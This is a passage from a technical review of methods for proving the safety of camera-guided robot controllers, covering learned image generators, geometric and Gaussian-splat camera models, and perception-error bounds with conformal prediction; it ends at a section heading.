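Cai and colleagues also introduced the braking problem described earlier, in which the controller knows the vehicle's speed but has to estimate the distance to an obstacle from a 32-by-32-pixel image. The grid has 100 by 100 cells and covers distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second. The generator has four latent variables.

The team simulated 5,000 runs per cell and found 3,463 cells that contain an unsafe start. Most of these are weak evidence about the controller, because no controller could stop in time from about 32 percent of the grid, even with full braking, which slows the vehicle by 7.93 metres per second every second.

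Composition alone did not prove any cell safe on a greyscale version that updates its command 20 times a second. The failure is clearest in the easiest cell, where the vehicle is almost 60 metres from the obstacle and moves at no more than 0.3 metres per second. It covers at most 1.5 centimetres per step, but a vehicle at the near edge of its cell still crosses into the next one. Rounding then expands the computed set to include all of that next cell, which is 60 centimetres long, so one more step can reach the cell after that. The computed set reaches the obstacle within five seconds.

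Unrolling two steps proved 384 cells safe, and unrolling three proved 2,669. That left 3,868 cells, or 38.7 percent of the grid, undecided. Longer unrolling would have made the combined network too large to analyse.

Slowing the controller down helped more. With ten commands a second, 7.4 percent of the cells stayed undecided, and with five a second, 3.5 percent did, because the vehicle moves further between roundings. The slower controllers drove slightly worse, with 1.7 and 4.4 percent more unsafe cells, so choosing a controller by how much of the grid a verifier could prove safe would have meant choosing the worst of the three.

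The team also analysed a colour version with attention layers, at ten commands a second. This analysis left 7.8 percent of the cells undecided and took 3,609 GPU-hours, compared with 374 for the greyscale version at the same rate. They warn that computing time could grow exponentially with more than two state variables.

The narrow latent ranges weaken these results more than the undecided cells do. The braking generator draws its four latent values from a standard normal distribution, but the proof covers only values between −0.01 and 0.01. About four in a billion random draws have all four values in that range. The proof therefore covers very little of the variety the generator can produce, and because the latent variables have no known meaning, nobody can say which weather or lighting it includes. Cai and colleagues list wider latent ranges among the goals that need faster verification.

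### Removing the latent variables

In *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, an earlier version of *Action-Guided Reachability*, Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue instead that if nobody can say what range a latent variable should have, the generator should not use latent variables. Their deterministic world model ĝ(x) generates exactly one image for each state.

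Training uses pairs of states and images, and minimises the sum of two losses. One measures the difference between the drawn image and the true one, with extra weight on dark pixels, because in these scenes the objects that matter are darker than the background. The other is the squared difference between the controller's outputs on the two images:

‖π(ĝ(x)) − π(o)‖².

This second loss trains the generator to prioritize details that change the robot's action. It also makes the generator specific to one controller, so a new controller may need a new generator.

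The revised paper tests the method on four simulated problems, including balancing a pole on a cart, swinging a pendulum and braking, using grey images of 96 by 96 pixels. The deterministic model's image error was 3 to 17 times lower than a GAN's. With the same verifier, its reachable sets over a run were 2 to 637 times smaller. Part of that reduction is automatic, because the deterministic model draws only one image per state and so gives the verifier fewer images to cover.

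Geng and colleagues also measured where the remaining excess comes from. They compared the computed sets with sampled runs and with sets that used the exact range of actions. On average, the generator and controller together caused 67 to 78 percent of the excess width, and the equations of motion caused the rest. The two networks' share rose from 36 to 62 percent for the smallest starting boxes to 83 to 96 percent for the largest. Cutting the starting set into smaller boxes is therefore worthwhile, but someone has to decide which variable to cut.

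The cart problem shows why it is difficult to choose which variable to cut. A single image shows the cart's position but not its velocity, so a rule that cuts whichever variable most affects the current action never cuts velocity. That rule left 86 percent of the starting set undecided after 800 seconds. But velocity determines what the camera will see a few frames later. Geng and colleagues' rule is also based on how far the actions diverge over later frames. It made a third of its cuts on velocity and left 8 percent undecided. On a braking problem with four state variables, the same rule did better than its competitors but still left 56 percent undecided.

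A deterministic camera model, which produces one image per state, is accurate in these simulations because the simulator also renders only one. A real corridor looks different in the morning and at night, and the model has no input for lighting. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that it may perform poorly with cluttered backgrounds and large changes in lighting.

### Latent variables with a physical meaning

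Akinwande and colleagues keep the variation but tie it to a physical quantity. The colour version of their stochastic world model has one latent variable, the sun's height above the horizon, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees. A proof over that range holds for every height of the sun, a condition that an engineer can understand and dispute.

They obtained this meaning by recording the sun's height along with each simulated frame and giving it to the network in training, so the generator did not have to invent its own variables. The state alone determines the early layers, which lay out the scene. The latent variable enters only at the last feature map and at the image itself, where it rescales and shifts each channel:

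(1 + γ(z)) · h + β(z).

Here h is a value computed from the state, and γ and β are linear functions of z plus a constant. The sun can therefore change the image's brightness and colour but can do little to change where the obstacle appears.

A verifier that works with linear bounds needs a way to handle the product γh, since both factors vary. If γ is at least a and h is at least b, then (γ − a)(h − b) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives

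γh ≥ a·h + b·γ − a·b.

The right-hand side is linear in γ and h. Three similar inequalities complete the bounds.

The colour model has about 29,000 parameters and trains in half a minute. On simulator frames held out of training, it scored 0.823 on a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical. Cai and colleagues' colour GAN, with 3.86 million parameters, scored 0.489. The comparison somewhat favours the new model, because it received the true height of the sun for each frame, while the GAN's latent variables stayed at the middle of their range.

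Akinwande and colleagues also built a more thorough verification procedure. For each cell, it first runs thousands of simulations looking for a collision. If it finds none, it computes reachable sets forward in time, splits the cell where the bounds are too loose, and tries unrolling. The last stage also works backward from collisions to show that no state in the forward set at some intermediate step can reach one in the time that remains.

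The table gives the results on the braking problem at 20 commands a second. A cell counts as unsafe if any run from it ends in a collision.

| Images and generator | Analysis | Proved safe | Unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, GAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Grey, GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour, world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

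On the greyscale version, the new procedure decided every cell that Cai and colleagues had left open, and only one of them was unsafe. The whole grid took 1,043 GPU-hours, nearly all of them on those cells. Working from both ends decided 3,774 cells, more than all the other proof methods combined. Unrolling decided only three, and the team does not yet know why. The test still uses Cai and colleagues' GAN with the same tiny latent box, so the complete result covers the same narrow set of images.

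The colour result covers fewer cells but a more useful range of conditions. The procedure settled more than 80 percent of the grid in 550 GPU-hours. It had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells, and the team estimates that finishing the grid would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total. The proof is also stricter than necessary because it lets the sun's height change freely between frames, so it covers runs in which the sun jumps from the horizon to overhead within a twentieth of a second.

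For the colour version, the team replaced the benchmark's perception network, which uses attention layers, with a convolutional one. A separate test compared how much computation the two networks required. It allotted each about 10 GPU-hours for the same block of the grid, and any time left over could go to other cells.

| Perception network | Parameters | Cells proved safe | Average distance error |
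|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.38 m |
| Small, with attention | 112,000 | 55 | 0.38 m |
| Original size, with attention | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.17 m |

The network that was hardest to verify was also more than twice as accurate as the others. A team that needs a proof today may therefore have to use a less accurate controller. Whether that makes the vehicle safer depends on how much the lost accuracy matters near the obstacle.

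### What connects the proof to the camera

The main objection to all this work is that the proof covers the controller's behavior only on images the generator can produce, and a real camera will eventually take one that it can't. Cai and colleagues say that safety with the GAN does not guarantee safety in the real world. Akinwande and colleagues write that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces".

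Even inside the simulator, the typical error of the colour world model is 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 30 of the 255 brightness levels. By comparison, some of the photograph benchmarks that verifiers could not solve in the 2025 competition allowed a change of only one level. The simulator's frames are therefore almost certainly outside the set of images that the proof covers. The controller may still read the right distance from them, but the evidence for that comes from tests, not from the proof.

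The researchers' main reply is that without a generator, engineers can only run tests, which is worse. Cai and colleagues present the method as analysis that goes beyond simulation. Akinwande and colleagues add that a proof becomes more informative as the generator becomes more faithful, and they plan to train on real camera images. They also cite evidence that failures found in learned world models also occur on real robots. This evidence supports using generators to find faults, since an engineer can test a suspected failure on the robot. It supports the proofs much less, because no single trial can confirm that failures are absent.

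Some claims about closing the gap have changed. Safe Autonomous Systems, the University of Florida laboratory where Geng works, announced in *New preprint* that it had transferred guarantees from its deterministic models to "the real image-based system". The 2025 version of the paper made this transfer using a statistical bound on how far the two closed loops drift apart, and the image-based system was a set of standard simulations. According to the revised paper, the certificates hold only for the loop with the generator, and the transfer remains future work.

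*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an assumption under which a safety proof that uses a learned camera model would also hold for the real system. The assumption is that for every state and every condition of the surroundings, some latent value makes the model generate an image within a distance ε of the true one. The verifier then has to consider every image within ε of a generated one. If the assumption holds, this larger set contains the true image at the first step, so the computed set of next states contains the true next state. The same argument applies at every later step, so a proof for the enlarged system also holds for the real one.

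The theorem is correct, but its assumption is very hard to establish because it concerns the worst image the camera could ever take. To test it, Ma and colleagues searched for the latent values that best reproduced each image in a set held out of training, and reported the average error. This average fell quickly as they raised the number of latent variables from 2 to 64. Each search gives a valid upper limit on the model's error for that one image, but the searches can't establish an ε that holds for images nobody has collected, however many are run.

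A larger ε also makes verification harder, because the verifier must account for every image within ε of a generated one. All the pixels can then vary again, which is the robustness problem that generators were meant to avoid. If ε has to be as large as the errors of current generators, the verifier will probably be unable to prove anything.

Ma and colleagues reduce computing time by sampling the starting states instead of covering them with cells. They draw 2,000 at random and try to verify each one for all latent values over K steps. Each proof begins from a single point, so the sets start small, and the number of proofs does not grow with the number of state variables. If the verifier succeeds on a share s of the samples, then with 95 percent confidence the robot is safe for K steps from at least a share s − 0.03 of all starting states from the same distribution. Even if all 2,000 succeed,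 the guarantee covers only 97 percent of starting states.

They also use certified training, concentrating on the starting states where the verifier's bounds are worst. They tested the method on a simulated aircraft, a simulated car, a simulated drone avoiding an obstacle, and a one-tenth-scale physical car in a miniature city. In all four, the guaranteed share was higher than for controllers trained with earlier safe-learning methods. For the physical car, they adapted the generator from the driving simulator using 400 real photographs, which they labelled with states by hand. The images were only 8 by 16 pixels for the physical car and 64 by 64 for the drone.

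The inputs of these generators also limit their use for robots that enter unfamiliar buildings. Each generator takes a position, an angle or a speed, and some take latent variables, but none takes a floor plan or the shape of an object. Katz and colleagues' generator learned one stretch of one runway. Covering a new building in the same way would require collecting labelled images there, training a new generator and running the verifier again. A generator for many buildings would need latent variables for the position of every wall and door, and the braking results already took hundreds of GPU-hours with two state variables and the height of the sun.

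## Proving safety with a geometric model of the scene

If the shapes and sizes of the objects in a scene are known, engineers can use geometry to write the equation that turns a robot's position into an image, and they do not need a learned generator. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) uses such an equation to verify a network that lands a simulated aircraft by camera. The scene contains only two lines, the left and right edges of a runway 40 metres wide and 3,000 metres long.

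### From a range of positions to a set of images

In an ideal pinhole camera, light from each point travels in a straight line through a tiny hole. A point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears at the horizontal image position

u = u₀ + F · X/Z,

where u₀ is the centre of the image and F is the focal length in pixels. A similar equation gives the vertical position. For the end of a runway line, X and Z follow from the aircraft's position and its pitch, the angle of its nose. A pinhole camera projects straight lines to straight lines, so the two projected ends determine the whole line in the image.

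Suppose a robot faces a wall 4 metres away, the focal length F is 200 pixels, and the edge of a door lies 1 metre to the right of the robot's planned path. The wall has brightness 50 and the door, to the right of the edge, has brightness 200. If the robot may be up to 4 centimetres to either side of its path, the edge's sideways distance X from the robot ranges from 0.96 to 1.04 metres, and the edge appears between 48 and 52 pixels right of the image centre. The four pixels in that range can therefore have any brightness from 50 to 200, and the rest stay fixed.

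Now suppose the policy's first layer subtracts the second of these pixels from the third, as an edge detector might. The door is on the right, so the third pixel is never darker than the second and the difference is never negative. A box of separate pixel ranges loses this fact and allows a difference of −150. Linear bounds in the edge's position e keep part of it. If b and c are the shares of the second and third pixels that the door covers, then

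b ≤ (52 − e)/3 and c ≥ (51 − e)/3.

Subtracting gives c − b ≥ −1/3, which is −50 brightness levels. Splitting the range at e = 50 gives the exact lower bound, zero, because the door always covers the whole third pixel in one half and never reaches the second pixel in the other.

### A camera written as a neural network

To use existing network verifiers, Santa Cruz and Shoukry expressed the camera as a ReLU network, calculating its weights from the geometry instead of training them. A ReLU network can only compute piecewise linear functions, so it cannot perform the division by Z exactly. They moved this division into the equations of motion by describing the aircraft's state in terms of where the two ends of a runway line appear in the image.

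For each pixel, the network tests whether the runway line crosses any of the pixel's four sides. Two line segments cross when the ends of each lie on opposite sides of the other, so the network can do this test by comparing signs. Two nonzero numbers a and b have the same sign exactly when |a + b| = |a| + |b|, and two ReLUs compute each absolute value. The test takes 68 neurons per pixel, or about 17,400 for each runway line in a 16-by-16 image.

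The paper states that this network produces the same images as the pinhole camera. That cannot be exactly true for black-and-white images, because a pixel jumps from 0 to 1 as the line enters it, while the output of a ReLU network changes continuously.

The proof divides the image coordinates into 4,096 cells. A program computes the aircraft's next state from the centre of each cell, then adds a margin to cover other starting points in the cell and commands that differ from the centre's by up to μ. The largest μ that still kept the aircraft out of an unsafe region was 1.1. A network verifier then checked cells one at a time to prove that the camera and controller together stay within that limit. It took 76 seconds per cell on average, so all 4,096 cells would take about 86 hours. The safety check covered two seconds of flight in 20 equal steps.

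Santa Cruz and Shoukry acknowledge that the model leaves out image noise and that the computation required grows with the number of pixels. The model also leaves out grass, shadows and runway lights. However, an engineer can list what a two-line model of the runway omits, which is hard to do for a trained generator.

### Scanned scenes

Gaussian splatting reconstructs a real scene from photographs as many soft ellipsoids called Gaussians, each with a centre, shape, colour and opacity. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) starts from such a scene and a range of camera poses (positions and orientations). It computes lower and upper limits for each colour channel of every pixel, and these limits hold for every pose in the range.

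An ordinary renderer computes a pixel in four steps. It expresses each Gaussian in the camera's coordinates, projects it onto the image as a blurred ellipse, and computes its effective opacity a at that pixel, which falls with distance from the ellipse's centre. It then blends the colours c from front to back:

pixel colour = the sum over all i of aᵢ · cᵢ · (the product of 1 − aⱼ over every Gaussian j in front of i).

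Abstract rendering replaces each number in this calculation with bounds that are linear in the camera's pose, using the same bound propagation as neural-network verifiers. Most of the operations are sums, products and exponentials, which those verifiers already handle, but two others needed new methods.

One is the inversion of the matrix that describes an ellipse's shape. The textbook formula divides by a quantity that can come close to zero, which makes the bounds enormous. Li and colleagues use a power series around a fixed matrix instead. For a single positive number x = x₀(1 − d), with d between −1 and 1, the series is

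1/x = (1/x₀)(1 + d + d² + … ),

and stopping after the k-th power leaves an error of at most |d|^(k+1) / (x₀(1 − |d|)). In a matrix example, this cut the width of the bounds from 1.22 to 0.70, close to the 0.66 that sampling found.

Long, thin Gaussians still produce loose bounds. For one such Gaussian, matrix entries that varied by at most 1.2 percent gave a range of 38 to 52 for one entry of the inverse. Retraining the scene with a penalty on thin shapes made the bounds much tighter.

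### When the depth order is uncertain

The other difficult operation is sorting the Gaussians by depth, which blending requires. Two Gaussians at similar depths can swap places in the order as the camera moves.

Suppose a pure red and a pure green Gaussian both have opacity 0.8 at some pixel. With red in front, the pixel's red value is 0.8, and with green in front it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A verifier that bounds the sorted list allows either Gaussian in each position, so its upper bound on red counts the red Gaussian in both, giving 0.8 + 0.16 = 0.96. The bound on green is also 0.96, so the pixel's upper bound is a bright yellow that no camera position produces, and with more colours it can be white.

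Li and colleagues avoid the list. For each pair, they use a switch that is 1 if the second Gaussian is in front of the first and 0 otherwise. The red value becomes

0.8 × (1 − 0.8 × switch),

which lies between 0.16 and 0.8, the exact range. The bounds still allow red and green to be 0.8 at once, which is impossible, but each Gaussian now counts only once. In a test with three Gaussians, sorting gave an upper bound of 0.6526 for one pixel's red value and the switches gave 0.575, while the highest sampled value was 0.574. The price is a comparison of every pair of Gaussians, so the program processes the image in small tiles and the Gaussians in batches to fit the memory of a graphics processor.

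### Run times and looseness

The table gives some of the team's results. The gap is the distance between a pixel's lowest and highest colour, averaged over the image. A gap of 0 means the colour is known exactly, and 1.73 means it could be anything. "Parts" is the number of pieces the team cut the range of poses into. Distances are in each scene's own units.

| Scene | Gaussians | Range of camera poses | Image | Parts | Time | Computed gap | Sampled gap |
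|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy bulldozer | 56,989 | ±0.1 in each direction | 80 × 80 | 20 | 45 min | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Toy bulldozer | 56,989 | ±0.3 radians of turn | 80 × 80 | 60 | 138 min | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Pine trees | 113,368 | ±10 in one direction | 72 × 72 | 200 | 82 min | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| OSM (synthetic) | 144,336 | ±0.01 in each direction, ±0.001 radians about each axis | 48 × 48 | 1 | 143 s | 0.69 | 0.04 |
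| Garden | 524,407 | ±0.05 in one direction | 100 × 100 | 1 | 306 s | 1.10 | 0.08 |
| Tree stump | 751,333 | ±0.002 in each direction | 200 × 200 | 1 | 10 min | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Airport | 878,217 | ±0.5 in each direction | 160 × 160 | 1 | 20 min | 0.64 | 0.07 |

Sampling misses some extreme colours, so the true gaps are somewhat larger than the sampled ones, but the bounds on the large scenes are still probably several times too wide. In the garden scene, the bounds allow the average pixel to take almost any colour over a movement that barely changes the sampled pictures. Dividing the poses into more parts tightens the bounds slowly. For the pine trees, going from 100 parts to 200 reduced the computed gap from 0.47 to 0.41 and raised the computing time from 48 to 82 minutes.

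These results concern only images. A later paper by Ji, Li and colleagues (2025), whose main title is also *Abstract Rendering*, passes the bounded images to networks that classify objects, detect them or estimate a pose. In one test, the camera circles an aircraft, and the method finds the viewing angles from which a classifier provably labels the aircraft correctly. The paper also covers neural radiance fields, which store a scene as a network that gives the colour and opacity at each point in space. Neither paper verifies a closed loop, which Li and colleagues list as future work.

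### Closing the loop with cut-out shapes

*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) does close the loop, but for much simpler scenes. It divides an image into objects, each with a mask that marks its pixels, and describes how each object moves in the image as the state changes. For two linked arms, the image of the first arm rotates by its joint angle, and the image of the second rotates by its own angle and shifts with the end of the first arm.

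An existing tool computes linear bounds on each object's pixels and mask over a range of angles. The method then layers the objects in a fixed order, which avoids the uncertain depth order of a splat scene. A second stage carries the bounds through the controller and the equations of motion to give a range of next states, and the procedure repeats from that range.

The team tested this on three standard control problems, a pole balanced on a cart, a pendulum and the two linked arms. The largest images had 100 by 100 colour pixels, or 30,000 numbers. For images of that size, computing the image bounds for one time step took 4 seconds for the pendulum, 17 for the cart and 26 for the arms. The computed sets stayed useful for several steps but widened over time, most of all for the second arm's angle. Controllers that took larger images as input tended to have looser bounds, either because large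 images are harder to bound or because those controllers learned less regular behaviour.

Estornell and colleagues consider the method best suited to simulation, because it requires a known state and a scene that can be separated into objects. A pole in front of a blank background can be separated this way, but a furnished room seen from a moving camera would be much harder, because new surfaces come into view as others disappear.

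### A pose estimator with a built-in error bound

A geometric model can also help to build the perception network. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, extend the runway method to any flat target made of polygons, such as a road sign. Their geometric camera model draws the target from any pose, which provides training images for a network that estimates the pose from the image. It also provides a grid of test poses for the following bound:

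error at any pose ≤ ε + (η + δ)(1 + L₁L₂).

Here ε is the largest error on the grid, η is the grid spacing, and δ is the greatest distance between two poses that give identical images. L₁ limits how fast the image changes with the pose, and L₂, which training keeps small, limits how fast the network's estimate changes with the image. Every pose lies near a tested one, so its image and the network's estimate cannot differ much from those at the tested pose.

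For a slow-vehicle sign between 0.35 and 1.5 metres away, the team tested 1.58 million poses. The largest position error was 375 millimetres. The calculated bounds were about 434 millimetres for position (50 × 1.1651 + 375.42) and 21.8 degrees for rotation. For runway markings scaled down to 30 by 10 centimetres and seen from 1.2 to 4 metres away, the bounds were 2.03 metres and 31.5 degrees. A two-metre position error would be too large for most uses at that range.

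Classical geometric solvers were more accurate than the network on typical images but failed more often. On the sign, one of the best solvers had a median error of 3.7 millimetres, compared with 57 millimetres for the network. However, the solver gave a usable answer for only 84 percent of poses, and some of those were off by up to 66 degrees. The network answered every time and was never off by more than 11.5 degrees.

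The proof has a gap in how it sets L₁ and δ. The calculation sets L₁ to 1, but the images are black and white, so an arbitrarily small movement can flip a pixel, and no finite L₁ can bound that jump. The paper explains that poses closer together than the grid spacing can give identical images, but the calculation sets δ to 0 because no two grid poses did. The published figures are therefore estimates, and the large synthetic tests don't confirm them because their poses came from the same grid. Grey pixels that change gradually as an edge crosses them would remove the jump, but L₁ would still have to be computed.

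The guarantee also holds only if the whole target is in view and the number of wrong pixels stays within a limit. For the sign, 100 wrong pixels would add √100 × 0.1651, or about 1.7 millimetres, to the bound. A large object in front of the sign or a general change in lighting would exceed the limit. To handle background objects, Santa Cruz and colleagues divide the poses into cells and, for each cell, erase every pixel that the target could not occupy. They tried this on 1,320 frames of the model runway from an event camera, which records changes in brightness. In the twelve frames they present, the background is removed and the errors are within the bound.

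### What a scan of a building could prove

If an owner scans a building into a splat scene, abstract rendering could in principle supply the camera equation for that building, and a closed-loop verifier could use the equation to prove that a robot never hits a wall there.

Nobody has yet done this, and the computing time is a serious obstacle. If one unit in the OSM scene is a metre, each calculation covers a square of floor 2 centimetres wide and a turn of 0.002 radians. Covering one square metre of floor at every heading would take 7.9 million calculations, or about 36 years on one graphics processor at 143 seconds each. A wheeled robot doesn't change its height or tilt, so it might need fewer calculations, each covering a larger range of positions and headings. But the bounds in that test were already loose, and the images were only 48 pixels wide.

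A finished proof would still depend on the accuracy of the scan. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *QuantileGS* that abstract rendering certifies how the rendered image varies but does not bound the error between its colours and those a camera records. They estimate that error with conformal prediction, which uses errors on held-out photographs to set limits for new pixels. With a target of 90 percent, the limits held for 89.6 percent of pixels on one standard collection of scenes and 92.1 percent on another. This guarantee holds on average over pixels, not for each image separately. At 90 percent, an image of 200 by 200 pixels would have on average about 4,000 pixels outside their limits, whereas a worst-case proof needs limits that hold for every pixel at once.

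Some of the error comes from simplifications in the renderer. Ji and colleagues give each Gaussian one fixed colour, although splat scenes usually let colour vary with the viewing direction. The certified images therefore lack the reflections on a polished floor, which move as the robot moves.

The scan also records the building at one time, under one set of lights, so it leaves out evening sun, a box later left in the corridor and people walking past. Li and colleagues show that an engineer can add some changes by hand. They computed bounds for trees that shift by up to a metre, change colour or become more transparent. A proof could likewise cover a chair standing anywhere in a marked area, but only if someone thought to add the chair to the scene. Lighting is harder because one lamp changes the colours of thousands of Gaussians together, and letting each colour vary separately would again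 allow impossible images.

As with a learned generator, each new building needs its own model and proof. Proofs for scanned buildings, however many, do not rule out a collision in an unscanned one.

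## Measuring perception error and proving the rest safe

Learned generators and scanned scenes are both attempts to supply the missing camera equation. Another approach leaves the camera out of the proof and bounds the perception network's error. It suits two-part policies, like the taxiing aircraft's, in which a simpler controller acts on a perception network's estimates.

Let q(x) be the true value of the estimated quantities in state x, such as the distance to a wall. The network's estimate is then

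y(t) = q(x(t)) + v(t),

where v(t) is the perception error. This equation assumes nothing, because v is simply whatever the network gets wrong. The assumption comes with the next step, which is to find a bound b that |v(t)| never exceeds during the run. A verifier can then check the controller and the dynamics against every error up to b, and nobody has to specify what the images look like.

Take the robot from earlier that halves its distance x from a line at every step. If it steers by an estimate with error v, its next position is 0.5x − 0.5v, so

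|next x| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.5b.

If b is 0.2 metres, a robot that starts within 0.2 metres of the line stays there forever, and one that starts further out moves steadily towards that strip. The proof takes only one line because all the difficulty lies in establishing b.

### Keeping the robot where its perception works

A perception network tends to make larger errors on images unlike those it was trained on. The error therefore depends on where the robot goes, which in turn depends on the error. In *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019) found a condition that resolves this circular dependence for robots with known linear dynamics.

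They assume that the error grows at a limited rate, S, as the robot moves away from a state in the training data. If e is the largest error during the run, R the largest error on the training images and D the robot's greatest distance from the training states, then

e ≤ R + S·D.

The controller and the dynamics determine how far an error can push the robot. If D₀ is the distance it would stray with perfect perception and G is the factor by which errors turn into displacement, then

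D ≤ D₀ + G·e.

Substituting the second inequality into the first gives

e ≤ (R + S·D₀)/(1 − S·G), provided that S·G is less than 1.

The two inequalities give the term S·D₀ in this formula, although the published version has D₀. The robot's position at each step depends only on earlier errors, so the argument is not circular. The resulting D must also lie within the distance over which the rate S applies.

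As a made-up example, suppose R is 0.05 metres, S is 0.2, D₀ is 0.1 metres and G is 2. The error then stays below 0.12 metres and the robot stays within 0.33 metres of its training data. A more reactive controller with G = 4 raises these limits to 0.35 and 1.5 metres, and with G = 5 there is no limit. Dean and colleagues also show that the condition cannot be relaxed for some systems, because an error pattern with slope S can be constructed that stops the robot from settling at its target.

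The experiments used a driving simulator, where a vehicle followed a fixed route using 800-by-600-pixel dashboard images. One perception system was a convolutional network trained on about 30,000 images, and another matched each image to a database of about 200 reference views. Two standard controllers, designed without the condition, drove the vehicle away from the training data until perception failed, while controllers designed with the condition kept the vehicle close to that data.

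The weak part of the guarantee is S, which Dean and colleagues estimated by collecting more images around each training state and taking the steepest rise in error. A true upper limit on S needs an added margin that depends on how fast the error could change between samples, which must again be assumed. The number of samples needed also grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

### Working backwards from safety

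In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) instead start by calculating how much perception error the controller can tolerate, then measure how often the network stays within that tolerance.

The method divides the states into cells. In each cell, a linear regression on sample images predicts the network's typical output from the true value, which accounts for any consistent bias. An optimiser then finds the largest radius around that prediction within which no estimate can make the controller break the safety requirement. A program checker confirms the result on the controller's actual code.

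The main test used a simulated electric vehicle with LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings in images of 512 by 256 pixels. The team collected at least 300 images per cell, on roads with two, four or six lanes, by day and at dawn. In several cells of the finest grid, over 90 percent of the network's estimates fell within the tolerance. The share rose when the test images showed only two-lane roads. Tests with a robot that drives between crop rows showed the same general pattern.

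In a band of cells that included the centre of the lane, however, the share was close to zero, because Hsieh and colleagues required that the distance from the target never increase. For the halving robot, this means |v| ≤ |x|, so the tolerance shrinks to zero at the line, where even a tiny error moves the robot away. A weaker requirement, that the robot stay within 1 metre of the line, would tolerate an error of up to 1 metre anywhere in that range. The choice of property to prove can therefore make a good network look inadequate.

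The proof covers any network whose estimates stay within the tolerance, but nothing proves that LaneNet's do. Hsieh, Li and colleagues therefore describe the sets as approximations of the perception model in the 2022 journal version, *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*. The earlier paper also warns against reading the measured share as a probability of safety. The share is measured on images taken at states spread evenly over each cell, whereas a robot takes many images in one run. If the estimate from each of 100 images independently had a 90 percent chance of staying within the tolerance, all 100 would do so in about 3 runs out of 100,000. An estimate outside the tolerance may not cause a crash, but the proof no longer covers that run.

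### From 99 errors to a bound

Conformal prediction turns a list of measured errors into a bound that holds with a chosen probability. Suppose an engineer has N calibration errors, measured on data not used in training, and the robot is about to make one more. The method requires the N + 1 errors to be exchangeable, meaning every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this.

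The new error is then equally likely to take any rank from smallest to largest. The chance that it is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration error is therefore at least k/(N + 1). To make this chance at least 1 − α, the engineer takes

k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.

With 99 calibration errors and α = 0.05, k is 95, so the bound is the 95th smallest error. With α = 0.01, k is 99 and the bound is the largest error. With α = 0.005, k is 100, which exceeds the number of errors, so there is no finite bound. The calculation requires no assumption about the shape of the error distribution.

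A robot makes a perception error at every step, and a proof about a whole run requires every error to stay within its bound. The errors within one run are usually related, because a shadow that causes an error in one frame is often still there in the next. The simplest approach is a union bound: the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate chances, even when the failures are related. For T steps, the engineer collects N whole runs and calculates a separate bound for each step, with α/T in place of α.

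This widens the bounds quickly. With 99 runs, α = 0.05 and five steps, each step's bound can fail with probability at most 0.01, so it must be the largest of that step's 99 errors. With six steps, there is no finite bound. In general, the method needs at least T/α − 1 runs for T steps, or 1,799 runs for 90 steps.

Another option is to record only the largest error in each run. With 99 runs, the 95th smallest of these maxima bounds the error at every step of a new run with 95 percent probability, whatever the run's length. But the worst moment in a run sets this bound, and the verifier has to allow that much error at every step, which widens the reachable set.

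### Bounds that change with the state

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite et al., 2025) sets a separate bound on perception error in each part of the state space. Perception often fails in particular states, such as at a corner or at high speed, and the verification should not have to assume those errors when the robot is in other states.

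They cut the state space into M regions and divide α among them. For each region, a calibration run's score is its largest error inside that region, and the conformal formula turns these scores into a bound. The union bound now sums over M regions instead of T steps. With seven equal shares of α = 0.05, each region needs at least 139 runs that pass through it. A search program chooses the cuts using separate runs, because bounds calculated from the same runs used to choose the regions could be too low.

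At each step, a reachability tool then allows any error up to the bound for the current region. If the computed set crosses a border between regions, the tool must follow each part separately. It can merge similar branches into a slightly larger set to limit their number.

The first test was the mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must roll back and forth to climb a hill. A perception network estimated the car's position from a greyscale image of 400 by 600 pixels, while the controller received the velocity directly. Geng and colleagues simulated 4,000 runs of 90 steps each with blurred images and kept half of the runs for testing.

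The second test used a model of a racing car at one-tenth scale, turning a corner in a corridor. The car steered by lidar, which measures distances with a laser, so this result does not cover steering by camera. The controller always steered fully left or fully right.

The table compares the method's smallest reachable sets with those of an earlier method that varies the bound over time. Their size is the sum of the position ranges over all steps for the mountain car, and the floor area the sets cover for the racing car.

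| Robot | Bounds vary by | Size of reachable sets | Test runs within the error bounds | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | State, 7 regions | 4.360 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Mountain car | Time | 5.508 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| Racing car | State, 9 regions | 2.456 m² | 97.5% | 213 hours |
| Racing car | Time | 2.469 m² | 94.6% | 196 hours |

On the mountain car, the state-based sets were 21 percent smaller than the baseline's but took five times as long to compute. This reduction required fine enough cuts; with only two regions, the sets were much larger than the baseline's. On the racing car, the sets were only half a percent smaller, though the proved distance from the wall improved a little more, from 19.8 to 21.0 centimetres.

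Most of the branches in the racing car's analysis came from its controller, which switches sides whenever the estimated error changes sign. Limiting the tool to 25 branches per step cut the time to 49 hours but also reduced the proved distance from the wall to 9 centimetres.

### What the 95 percent ranges over

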